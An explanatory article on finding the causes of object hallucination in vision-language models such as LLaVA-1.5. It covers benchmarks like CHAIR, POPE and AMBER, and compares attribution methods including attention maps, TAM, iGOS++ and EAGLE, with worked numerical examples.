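# Using input attribution to locate and repair causes of hallucination in vision-language models

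## How a vision-language model produces a false description, and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. Sometimes a VLM describes things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. The most studied form is object hallucination, in which the model names an object that is not in the image or answers "yes" when a user asks whether it is.

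Input attribution is one way to look for the cause of a false description. An attribution method scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one chosen word of the output. The parts may be patches of the image, words of the question or words the model has already written. If the scores identify the real cause of a false word, they also suggest a repair, such as masking a patch or weakening the influence of the earlier text. Judging whether the scores identify the real cause takes some knowledge of how a VLM turns pixels into words and how researchers count the wrong words.

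### From pixels to image tokens

Many of the experiments use LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), a family of open models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original, which connects two existing networks, the image encoder of CLIP and the open, text-only chat model Vicuna. CLIP is trained to give an image and its matching caption similar vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, which comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

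LLaVA-1.5 resizes an image to 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, 576 in all. CLIP's encoder turns each patch into a vector. A small two-layer network, called the connector, converts each vector to the size of the language model's word vectors. The resulting 576 vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model before the user's question.

An image token can carry information from outside its own patch, because the encoder lets every patch exchange information with every other patch. The token for a piece of tablecloth, for example, may carry something about the plate beside it. Image tokens also don't correspond to words when they leave the connector. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that reading the connector's output through the model's vocabulary gives nothing meaningful.

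The count of 576 tokens is also specific to this model. InternVL3.5-14B starts from a larger image but merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, which leaves 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of an image separately and can reach 2,880 tokens in the set-up described in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). Attribution maps from different models therefore can't be compared cell by cell.

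LLaVA's developers kept the image encoder fixed while training the original model. They first trained the connector alone on about 595,000 image–caption pairs, then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 questions and answers. A GPT model wrote those answers from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) suspect that answers written this way contain details the images don't support, and that VLMs learn to produce such details themselves.

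### From image tokens to words

The language model holds more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It processes the sequence of image and word tokens in layers, and within each layer, attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. The output of attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and M is a mask that gives every later token a weight of zero. The layer adds the result to the token's vector, along with the output of a network that processes each token separately.

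Because the image tokens come before the question, the mask prevents the language model from using the question when it processes them. The words that follow the image tokens can still use information from them.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", which an earlier kind of captioning model produced for a photograph with no fork. If the logits for the last word were 2.0 for "fork", 1.5 for "spoon" and 0 for "carrot", and every other token had a negligible probability, the probabilities of these three words would be about 57%,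 35% and 8%.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would write "fork" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would write "fork" in a little over half of the runs. The decoding method affects how often a model hallucinates even when the model itself stays the same. Rohrbach and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and picks the best at the end. For one of their captioning models, 12.2% of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image when beam search kept five candidates, compared with 10.8% when it kept one, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. Beam search lowered this rate for most of the other models.

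The chosen token is added to the input, and the model runs again to choose the next one. If the model wrongly outputs "fork", that word becomes part of the text it continues, so it may well go on to mention a knife.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates text that contradicts the image from text that contradicts knowledge of the world. Text can contradict the image by misstating an object (peaches instead of apples), an attribute (the colour or shape of a clock), or a relation (a computer mouse to the right of a book when it is to the left). The boundaries between these categories are a matter of convention. For example, the survey classifies a wrong count as an object error, while *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) classifies it as an attribute error. Leaving out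 an object usually does not count as hallucination, because nobody expects a caption to list everything.

A factual error differs from a failure to describe the image correctly. If a VLM correctly describes a glass pyramid in a courtyard but places the Louvre in Egypt, it lacks the right fact, and changing how it uses the image patches will not supply that fact. An output can also agree with its source and still be factually wrong. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives a text-only example in which an outdated passage names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies the name agrees with the passage but is wrong about who holds the office today. Some errors are hard to classify. When a VLM calls the lungs in a COVID-19 patient's X-ray healthy, it may have failed to detect the signs of disease or lacked the knowledge to interpret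 them.

### CHAIR: absent objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the oldest measure in common use. It relies on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. A program uses a list of synonyms to find the words in a caption that refer to any of these kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks them against the marked objects and the captions people wrote for the same image. CHAIRi is the share of named objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that name at least one absent object.

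Suppose a caption names a person, a table, a cup, a laptop and a dog, but the image contains no dog. CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are absent from the image, is 1/5, or 20%. If the model also writes three captions that each name five objects, all present, CHAIRi over the four captions falls to 1/20, or 5%. CHAIRs, the share of captions that name at least one absent object, is 1/4, or 25%. CHAIRs tends to rise with caption length because longer captions give a model more chances to name an absent object.

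The scores also depend on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA to "generate a short caption of the image", its CHAIRs was 32.7%. When they asked it to "provide a brief description of the given image", the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words and CHAIRs rose to 62.7%. The change of prompt also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and another model on CHAIRi. CHAIR figures from two papers are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes that CHAIR covers only the objects in a fixed vocabulary. An invented chandelier, which is outside that vocabulary, does not raise the score.

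### POPE: yes-or-no questions, and their faulty labels

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid these problems. They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In the test's three versions, the absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the dataset ("popular"), or because they often appear alongside objects in the image ("adversarial"). A fork would be an adversarial choice for a picture with a knife. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

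F1 rewards a bias toward answering "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%. Random guessing has the same accuracy, 50%, but an F1 of only 50%. On POPE's adversarial questions, the original LLaVA answered "yes" 99.1% of the time and scored an F1 of 67.0%. The developers of LLaVA-1.5 attributed this to a lack of yes/no questions in the first model's training. After they added short-answer data, a better connector and higher-resolution images, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 84.2%. A POPE score can therefore change because a model answers "yes" more or less often, as well as because it uses the image better, so the share of "yes" answers should be reported with the score.

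Many of the labels are wrong too. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions that POPE marks "yes", 9.3% concerned an object that was not there (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, for example) and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For the questions marked "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the errors, dropped the ambiguous questions and tested 17 models on both sets of labels. Three of them show how much can change (all figures are averages over the three versions):

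| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | "Yes" to absent objects, of 1,500 on POPE | Share of "yes" answers on POPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 217 | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | 76 | 45.5% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 40 | 41.2% |

The model at the top of the original ranking affirmed absent objects almost three times as often as the second-ranked model. On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers roughly doubled for most models after relabelling, because many of them had counted as correct under the old labels. Some correct answers had also been marked wrong. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on faster VLM agents, examined 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong. Under RePOPE's labels, 137 of them were correct, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. If a repair gains only a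 point or two on the original POPE, label errors could account for more than the whole gain.

Yes-or-no questions are also easier than description. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4V could confirm a whisk next to a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but named a "fork" when it had to identify several objects at once.

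### AMBER and MMStar: what a low error rate can hide

A model can get a perfect CHAIR score by mentioning only one object that is clearly in the image. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 1,004 images that also measures Cover, the share of an image's annotated objects that the description mentions. If the image in the imaginary dog example has ten annotated objects, its caption has an error rate of 20% and a Cover of 40% (4/10). Shortening the caption to just the person and the table lowers the error rate to zero, but it also lowers Cover to 20%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.8% on AMBER's version of CHAIR, with a Cover of 51.0%. GPT-4V had a lower error rate (4.6%) and a higher Cover (67.1%), so reducing errors doesn't have to reduce Cover. However, *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) found that repairs that reduce errors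 often reduce detail as well.

AMBER also has yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. It computes precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", so a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of zero instead of 66.7%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3% on existence but only about 65% on attributes and on relations, so a repair shown to work only on objects addresses the easier part of the problem.

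MMStar tests general ability. If a repair lowers a model's CHAIR score but also its MMStar score, it has damaged something else. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found that models could answer many "visual" questions without the picture. Gemini Pro got 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, from the text alone, where guessing gets about 22%. MMStar therefore leaves out questions that more than two of eight language models could answer without the images. People picked its 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the rest, covering perception, reasoning, science and mathematics.

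### Attributing and intervening

None of these benchmarks shows why a model wrote "fork". Input attribution scores parts of the input by how much they contribute to the word's logit or probability. The scores are a hypothesis about which parts matter. An intervention tests this hypothesis by changing a part of the input, running the model again and checking whether it still writes "fork".

The image tokens with the highest attribution scores are not always the ones whose removal most changes the output. Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects that were in the image, and replaced chosen image tokens with an average token. Replacing the tokens at the object's location and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, made the model drop the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing the 40 tokens scored highest by integrated gradients, an attribution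 method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each token, had less effect. However, Neo and colleagues kept only images where hiding the object behind noise made the model stop identifying it, which favours tokens at the object's location. A hallucinated object has no location in the image, so the search for its cause can't start there.

In the broccoli picture, Rohrbach and colleagues compared the caption with the predictions of two simpler models. The model that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the one that used only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. The preceding text is therefore a plausible cause of the hallucination, but the comparison doesn't show that the captioning model relied on it, because nobody changed the text or the image to test this.

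Researchers have proposed three main causes for errors like this one. First, the language prior, meaning what the model would tend to generate from the text alone, may be strong enough to override the image. Contrastive decoding, a repair based on this idea, pushes the model away from what it predicts when its input is damaged. Second, a region of the image may mislead the model, as when a handle at the edge of the plate resembles a fork's. Third, the image tokens may contain the evidence that there is no fork, but the language model may fail to use it when it picks the word.

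## Methods for tracing a word back to image regions or to text

To test these explanations, researchers need to separate the text's influence on a word from the image's, and one image region's influence from another's. The faster methods read numbers that the model computes anyway, so an attention map takes almost no extra computation. The slower methods change the image and measure the effect on the word, which is much closer to testing a cause, but the most thorough search over image regions takes between four and thirteen minutes per caption.

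### Attention maps

Each layer of a VLM computes attention several times in parallel, and each calculation is called an attention head. To draw an attention map for LLaVA-1.5, one averages the last position's attention weights on the image tokens over the heads and overlays the averages on the image as a 24 × 24 grid. The sum of these averages is the image's total share of attention.

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024), in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, plotted the share of attention that image tokens receive in each layer of a 32-layer model. It fell steeply over the first five layers, then stayed far below the shares of the user's question and the system prompt (the fixed instructions that come before the image) until it rose again in the last layer. The researchers also cut off all the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B at successive layers. Accuracy depended on those tokens until about layer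 12 on ScienceQA (school science questions), layer 18 on TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) and layer 24 on POPE. Image tokens therefore still affected the answers through much of the network, even with a small share of attention.

One reason for the mismatch is that an attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector reaches another token, but not what the vector contains. The vector may raise the logit for "fork", lower it or leave it unchanged. Some tokens, called attention sinks, also draw a large share of attention while carrying little relevant content. They appear on an attention map as bright spots unrelated to the word.

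Image information can also reach the answer indirectly, through the text tokens. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found that the tokens of the user's request store information about the whole image, and that VLMs could write detailed descriptions without direct access to the image tokens. A map of the attention from the answer to the image would miss this route. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* instead intervenes on the model, blocking chosen attention links between image and text tokens to look for such routes.

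An attribution map also depends on which layer and word are chosen. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) used attention analysis and interventions on long answers, and found that the image's influence is concentrated in the middle layers and early in the answer. A map from a late layer or for a late word may be nearly empty for that reason alone.

### Reading image tokens as words

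The logit lens takes the matrix W, which normally turns the model's final vector into logits, and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. If h is the vector of one image token after layer l, then softmax(Wh) gives that token a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The probabilities of "fork" across all the image tokens form a map.

In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) defined a model's internal confidence in an object as the highest probability that the object's name reaches at any image token in any layer. They computed it for the 80 COCO objects in 5,000 images, using two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B. Internal confidence tended to be higher for objects that were in the image than for objects that weren't. In LLaVA, the image tokens with the highest probabilities for an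 object also tended to lie where the object was. *VisER* (2026), a hallucination detector, uses the same probabilities from a single layer as evidence that an object in the answer is in the image.

A low probability doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a layer may store it in a form that the output matrix can't decode. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found that on Qwen3 models the plain logit lens separates present from absent objects only in the late layers. Transforming the image tokens, which the paper calls a verbalization lens, made the separation nearly perfect across layers, so the earlier layers also contained the information.

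A more basic limit of the logit lens as an attribution method is that it can't show whether the model used the evidence in the image tokens. The attention mask keeps later words from affecting those tokens, so the lens gives the same map for "fork" whatever the user asks and whether or not the model writes "fork". The lens measures what the image tokens contain, so it is still useful for checking whether evidence was available.

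The same limit applies to Token Activation Map (TAM), which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*. TAM starts from a raw map A = max(0, Fw), where F holds the final vectors of the image tokens and w is the output matrix's row for the word. This is the logit lens at the last layer, without the softmax and with negative scores set to zero. Raw maps of related words overlap. In a caption by Qwen2-VL-2B, for example, the raw map for "fork" also highlighted areas that belonged to "plate", which came earlier in the caption.

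TAM removes this overlap in three steps:

- It computes a raw map for every token of the prompt and the earlier answer, and averages these maps into one interference map E. Tokens more closely related to "fork" get more weight, and earlier copies of "fork" itself get none.
- It subtracts sE from A, choosing the number s that makes the remaining difference as small as possible (by least squares).
- It smooths the result to remove isolated bright spots. For each position, a filter sorts the nine values in a 3 × 3 window and averages them, with most weight on those near the median.

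Li, Wang and colleagues scored each map by dividing the area shared by the highlighted region and the annotators' outline of the object by the total area the two covered. On COCO captions from Qwen2-VL-2B, raw attention scored 8.2%, the unprocessed activation map 21.2% and TAM 27.4%. Attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers to capture indirect influence, scored only 5.7%. *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (2025) takes a similar approach to TAM, combining maps from several image scales and suppressing activations from irrelevant earlier words.

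These scores apply only to objects that are in the image. For a hallucinated fork, the subtraction may be harmful. If the plate led the model to write "fork", TAM treats the plate's region as interference and removes it, although that region caused the hallucination.

### Gradient maps

A gradient measures how much a small change in one number inside the model would change the logit of a chosen word, so unlike the raw activation map, it depends on the output. Zhang and colleagues' LLaVA-CAM uses the feature maps Aₖ of a chosen layer, each holding one feature's value at every image position. It computes the gradient of the answer's summed logits with respect to these maps and uses it to derive a weight αₖ for each map. The heat map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), which keeps only the positions that favour the answer. Because gradients are noisy, LLaVA-CAM averages the heat maps from several copies of the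 image, each with random noise added.

Summing the logits over an answer combines the scores of all its words, so the resulting map may not explain the word "fork". The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes to the input. If a picture contains two forks and either alone would be enough for the model to write "fork", a small change to one may barely affect the logit, and the map may give little weight to either.

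Another family of methods weights the attention maps by their gradients and combines them across layers. *Seeing It or Not?* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in VaLSe, a system that produces such maps and then uses them to adjust the model. VaLSe starts with a table of contributions C in which each token contributes only to itself. In each layer, it multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, drops the negative products and sums over the heads to get a matrix Ā, then updates the table by the rule C ← C + ĀC.

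This rule captures indirect influence that a plain attention map misses. Suppose a word in the question attends to an image token with weight 0.5 in one layer, and the answer attends to that word with weight 0.4 in the next. The image token then contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the answer, even though the answer never attended to it directly. VaLSe also computes a map for a meaningless special token and suppresses the positions with high values in that map, since these are probably attention sinks.

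Such methods use a lot of memory because they have to store the attention weights and gradients of every head in every layer, as *FastRM* (2024) points out. Even plain attention maps can need extra work, because the commonly used fast attention code doesn't return the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues had to rewrite that code for their comparison.

### Insertion and deletion curves

An attribution map can highlight the right object even when the model relied on something else. Insertion and deletion curves test a map's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model relied on. Insertion starts from an image with no useful content, such as a heavily blurred copy, and restores the regions one at a time, highest attribution score first. Deletion starts from the full image and removes the regions in the same order. Researchers record the probability of the original word at each step.

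Take an imaginary photograph with four regions: a fork, a plate, a table and a wall. A map ranks them in that order for the word "fork", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Step | Shown during insertion | Probability of "fork" | Left during deletion | Probability of "fork" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nothing | 0.10 | everything | 0.80 |
| 1 | fork | 0.60 | plate, table, wall | 0.30 |
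| 2 | fork, plate | 0.80 | table, wall | 0.15 |
| 3 | fork, plate, table | 0.85 | wall | 0.10 |
| 4 | everything | 0.80 | nothing | 0.10 |

The score is the area under each curve. With four equal steps, this is a quarter of the sum of the five probabilities, with the first and last halved. The insertion score is (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40)/4 = 0.675, and the deletion score is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05)/4 = 0.25. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Reversing the ranking, so that it runs from wall to fork, would swap the two scores. A random ranking therefore gives equal insertion and deletion scores on average, so the gap between them is a quick check on whether a map contains any information.

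Li, Wang and colleagues object to using tests of this kind on VLMs because hiding part of the image changes the text the model writes, so the word in question may never appear. The usual workaround is to keep the original text fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to each word. This makes the curves well defined, but the model wrote the earlier words with the whole image available, so they may still carry information about the hidden regions.

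### Optimised masks

If insertion and deletion define a good map, one can search for the map that does best on them. iGOS++, a method designed for image classifiers, does this with gradient descent. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapted it to VLMs in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* The mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, and it mixes the image I with a blurred copy Ĩ:

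Φ(M) = I × M + Ĩ × (1 − M)

Where M is 1 the original pixel stays, and where M is 0 the blurred one replaces it. The method then looks for the mask that minimises

f(Φ(M)) − f(Φ(1 − M)) + g(M),

where f is the log-probability of the words to be explained. The first term is small when blurring the selected area makes the words unlikely. The second is large when showing only that area makes them likely. The penalty g keeps the blurred area small and smooth, so the optimiser can't simply blur everything. The important regions are those where M ends up near 0.

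The original method used separate masks for insertion and deletion. Xing and colleagues merged them into one, which cut the time per example from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds and lowered the scores slightly on most tests. They also added a penalty that fades out during the optimisation to make the search less likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, the masks for LLaVA-1.5-7B had an insertion score of 0.811 and a deletion score of 0.366. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, scored 0.441 and 0.679, which is worse than a random ranking would do on average. IIA, a newer gradient method, came close to the masks on this model, with 0.805 and 0.401. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, however, IIA scored 0.551 and 0.576 while the masks scored 0.778 and 0.305, so a method's success on one VLM is weak evidence that it works on another.

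These results cover only answers that clearly depended on the image. Xing and colleagues removed the rest beforehand, which left 35% of the MMVP questions. This is sensible for finding the important region, but it excludes hallucinations that come mostly from the text. The masks also depend on the penalties and the replacement image. Using a blank image instead of a blurred one lowered the insertion score on MMVP from 0.811 to 0.644, and using random noise lowered it to 0.696.

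### Searching over regions: EAGLE

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE (Explaining Autoregressive Generation by Language priors or Evidence), a method that uses no gradients. EAGLE treats the VLM as a black box that takes a partly hidden image and returns the probabilities of chosen words. The words can be a whole caption or a single token.

EAGLE first divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Their borders tend to follow visible edges, so a region is more likely to match an object or part of one than a square patch is. Let V be the set of all N regions and S a subset of them. EAGLE scores S in two ways:

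- The insight score measures sufficiency. It is the sum of p(word | S) over the chosen words, with only the regions in S visible.
- The necessity score is the sum of 1 − p(word | V∖S), with every region except those in S visible. It is high when removing S makes the words unlikely.

Both probabilities also depend on the prompt and the original earlier words, which stay fixed. The objective F(S) is the sum of the two scores. In the four-region example, the fork's region alone gives a probability of 0.60 and the other three regions together give 0.30, so F = 0.60 + (1 − 0.30) = 1.30. For the wall's region, F = 0.10 + (1 − 0.85) = 0.25.

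EAGLE ranks the regions with a greedy search, because finding the best subset of 64 regions by brute force would mean checking 2⁶⁴ subsets, or about 18 billion billion. It tries each region on its own and keeps the one with the highest F. It then tries adding each remaining region to the first, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all of them. The first round takes N evaluations, the second N − 1, and so on down to 1, for a total of (N² + N)/2, or 2,080 with 64 regions. Each evaluation needs the probabilities for two images, one showing S and one hiding it. To draw the heat map, EAGLE goes down the ranking and lowers the value at each step by the amount that F changed.

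A greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination. If a handle and a set of tines suggest a fork only together, neither will stand out in the first round. EAGLE also can't separate two things that fall in the same superpixel. Smaller regions help, but the number of evaluations grows roughly with the square of the number of regions. Going from 36 regions (666 evaluations) to 64 raised the insertion score on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.687 to 0.701. The deletion score barely changed and was best at 50 regions.

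Chen, Guo and colleagues compared EAGLE with LLaVA-CAM and the adapted iGOS++ on short captions of COCO images. The scores below average over all the words of a caption:

| Model | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds | GPU memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 15 | 37 GB |
| | iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 36 | 48 GB |
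| | EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 258 | 16 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 22 | 47 GB |
| | iGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 | 63 | 97 GB |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 436 | 18 GB |
| InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 | 0.624 | 54 | 82 GB |
| | iGOS++ | 0.627 | 0.573 | 40 | 61 GB |
| | EAGLE | 0.767 | 0.465 | 804 | 12 GB |

EAGLE did best on every model by a wide margin. It was 7 to 20 times slower than the other two methods but needed much less memory, because it stores no gradients. LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion scores are almost equal on all three models, so by this test its ranking of the regions is hardly better than a random one. The gap between the two scores is larger for iGOS++ but still small, and the method looks much worse here than in Xing and colleagues' own tests. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Xing and colleagues rescaled the probabilities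 and kept only answers that depended on the image.

Averaging over whole captions makes every method look weaker, since words like "is" and "the" barely respond to the image. When Chen, Guo and colleagues kept only the words whose scores changed by more than 0.2 when the whole image was hidden, EAGLE's insertion and deletion scores on LLaVA-1.5-7B were 0.534 and 0.281, compared with 0.410 and 0.382 for iGOS++. EAGLE's lead was smaller on the same model's whole answers to the MMVP questions, where its insertion and deletion scores were 0.796 and 0.747, compared with 0.772 and 0.770 for iGOS++. The words of these answers stay fairly likely even with much of the image missing, which leaves less change to attribute to particular image regions.

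EAGLE has an advantage in these comparisons because it optimises essentially what the metrics measure. Its insight score corresponds to the insertion curve and its necessity score to the deletion curve. An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions is consistent with this. Removing the necessity score barely changed insertion (from 0.701 to 0.698) but worsened deletion from 0.460 to 0.525. Removing the insight score lowered insertion to 0.618 and hardly changed deletion.

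The pointing game is a better comparison because no method optimises it directly. A map succeeds if its highest point falls inside the box that annotators drew around the object named in the caption. For single words from LLaVA-1.5-7B, EAGLE succeeded 81% of the time, iGOS++ 66%, LLaVA-CAM 25% and TAM 18%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 78%, 67%, 22% and 54%, respectively. EAGLE's advantage is therefore real for objects that are in the image, but the pointing game can't test the methods on objects that aren't.

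TAM's poor result on LLaVA-1.5-7B is surprising, because Li, Wang and colleagues had found that it improved on the plain activation map on that model too. Part of the difference may come from the pointing game, which depends on a single point, so one stray bright spot can make a map fail even if it otherwise covers the object well. TAM is also much faster, taking 1.7 seconds per word on this model compared with 283 for EAGLE. It seems a reasonable choice for a quick look at a newer model such as Qwen2.5-VL. EAGLE has better support for deciding which region to remove from an image, which is how Chen, Guo and colleagues use it on hallucinated answers.

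### Separating the influence of the image from that of the text

All of these maps rank image regions, even for a word that doesn't depend on the image. The simplest way to measure how much a word depends on the image is to run the model again with the same question and earlier words but a null image, meaning a blank or uniform one. Some researchers use a blurred or noisy copy of the original instead. If the word remains just as likely, it probably came from the text.

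Xing and colleagues compare a word's probability given the original image and given a blurred copy, using the log-likelihood ratio log p(word | image) − log p(word | blurred image). Suppose the probability of "fork" is 0.57 with the original image. If it is 0.50 with the blurred copy, the ratio is only 0.13 and the word depends mostly on the text. If it drops to 0.10, the ratio is 1.74 and the word depends heavily on the image. The ratios of the individual tokens add up to the ratio of the whole answer. Xing and colleagues use the ratio to choose which tokens to explain with iGOS++. VaLSe selects words in the same way, but with a noise image instead of a blurred one.

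In the test, 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on MMVP lost less than 30% of their probability when the image was fully blurred, compared with 3.3% for Cambrian-8B, which combines several image encoders.

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, divide the difference between the two probabilities by the larger of them, which gives a score between −1 and 1. They call a token image-positive if its score is at least 0.25, image-negative (the image makes the word less likely) if it is below −0.25, and image-invariant otherwise. In the first "fork" example above, the score is (0.57 − 0.50)/0.57 = 0.12, so the word is image-invariant.

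They applied this to descriptions of 500 COCO images by a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, comparing each image with a very noisy copy. Most of the hallucinated objects were image-invariant, which fits the idea that they come from the text. However, most of the objects that were really there were image-invariant too. About 95% of the hallucinations also lay within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but this is weak evidence because most tokens in the descriptions are image-invariant, so almost any word will have one nearby.

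Correct words can appear independent of the image when earlier text makes them predictable. Xing and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 who made a painting, and it answered Leonardo da Vinci. When they blurred the painting, the model named Vincent van Gogh instead, so the answer depended on the image. Yet most of the tokens in "Leonardo da Vinci" kept nearly the same probability with the blurred image, because the rest of the name follows from the text once the first token is in place. An early phrase such as "a dinner table" can also make the next few objects predictable. Testing the first token of a name is safer, but even then the result describes the word's dependence on the image given everything the model has already written.

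Chen, Guo and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the probability of a word may rise and then fall as regions are added to an image. Suppose "fork" has a probability of 0.50 with no image, and adding four regions one at a time changes it to 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50. Comparing only the first and last values gives a difference of zero, even though the first region strongly supports the word and the other three count against it. This matters a lot for hallucinations, because a misleading region and a region with contrary evidence could cancel out in the same way.

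EAGLE's influence score uses the whole curve instead of the end points. It takes the probability after each added region, subtracts the lowest of these probabilities, and adds up the differences:

I = Σᵣ (pᵣ − minⱼ pⱼ)

A larger score means the word depends more on the image. For the curve that rises and falls, I = 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.95, so the score detects the dependence that the simple comparison misses. For a word whose probability stays at 0.50 throughout, the score is zero.

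The formula takes its minimum only over images with at least one region, which excludes the empty image. If the probability of "fork" rises from 0.10 with no image to 0.80 with the first region and then stays there, the influence score is zero, just as it would be for a word that doesn't depend on the image. The null-image comparison would detect this change, so it makes sense to report both.

There is also some doubt about which formula EAGLE uses. The main text adds up the distances above the lowest probability, while the algorithm in the supplement adds up the distances below the highest. The two formulas can rank words in opposite order. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the formula in the main text gives 2.1 and the one in the supplement gives 0.7. For 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, they give 0.7 and 2.1 respectively.

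Neither the null image nor the influence score identifies which part of the text a word came from. TAM offers a rough guide. It also scores each earlier word by how strongly that word's final vector favours the new word, and displays these scores on the same scale as the image map. Showing that "plate" caused "fork" would still require intervening on the earlier text.

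## The view that the language prior overrides the image

Many researchers think that VLMs hallucinate mainly because of the language prior. In their account, evidence from the image reaches the point where the model picks a word, but the prior outweighs it. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture that shows Snow White with only six dwarfs. LLaVA-1.5-13B gives the number of dwarfs as "seven" with or without the picture. If this account is right, a repair can estimate what the model would have written without the image and subtract that from the prediction, without having to find a misleading patch.

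### Which objects models invent, and when

The earliest evidence comes from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, in which Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared captions with and without hallucinated objects. They found that hallucinated objects often appear in the same descriptions as the caption's other objects, have a low probability when the model writes them, and come late in the text.

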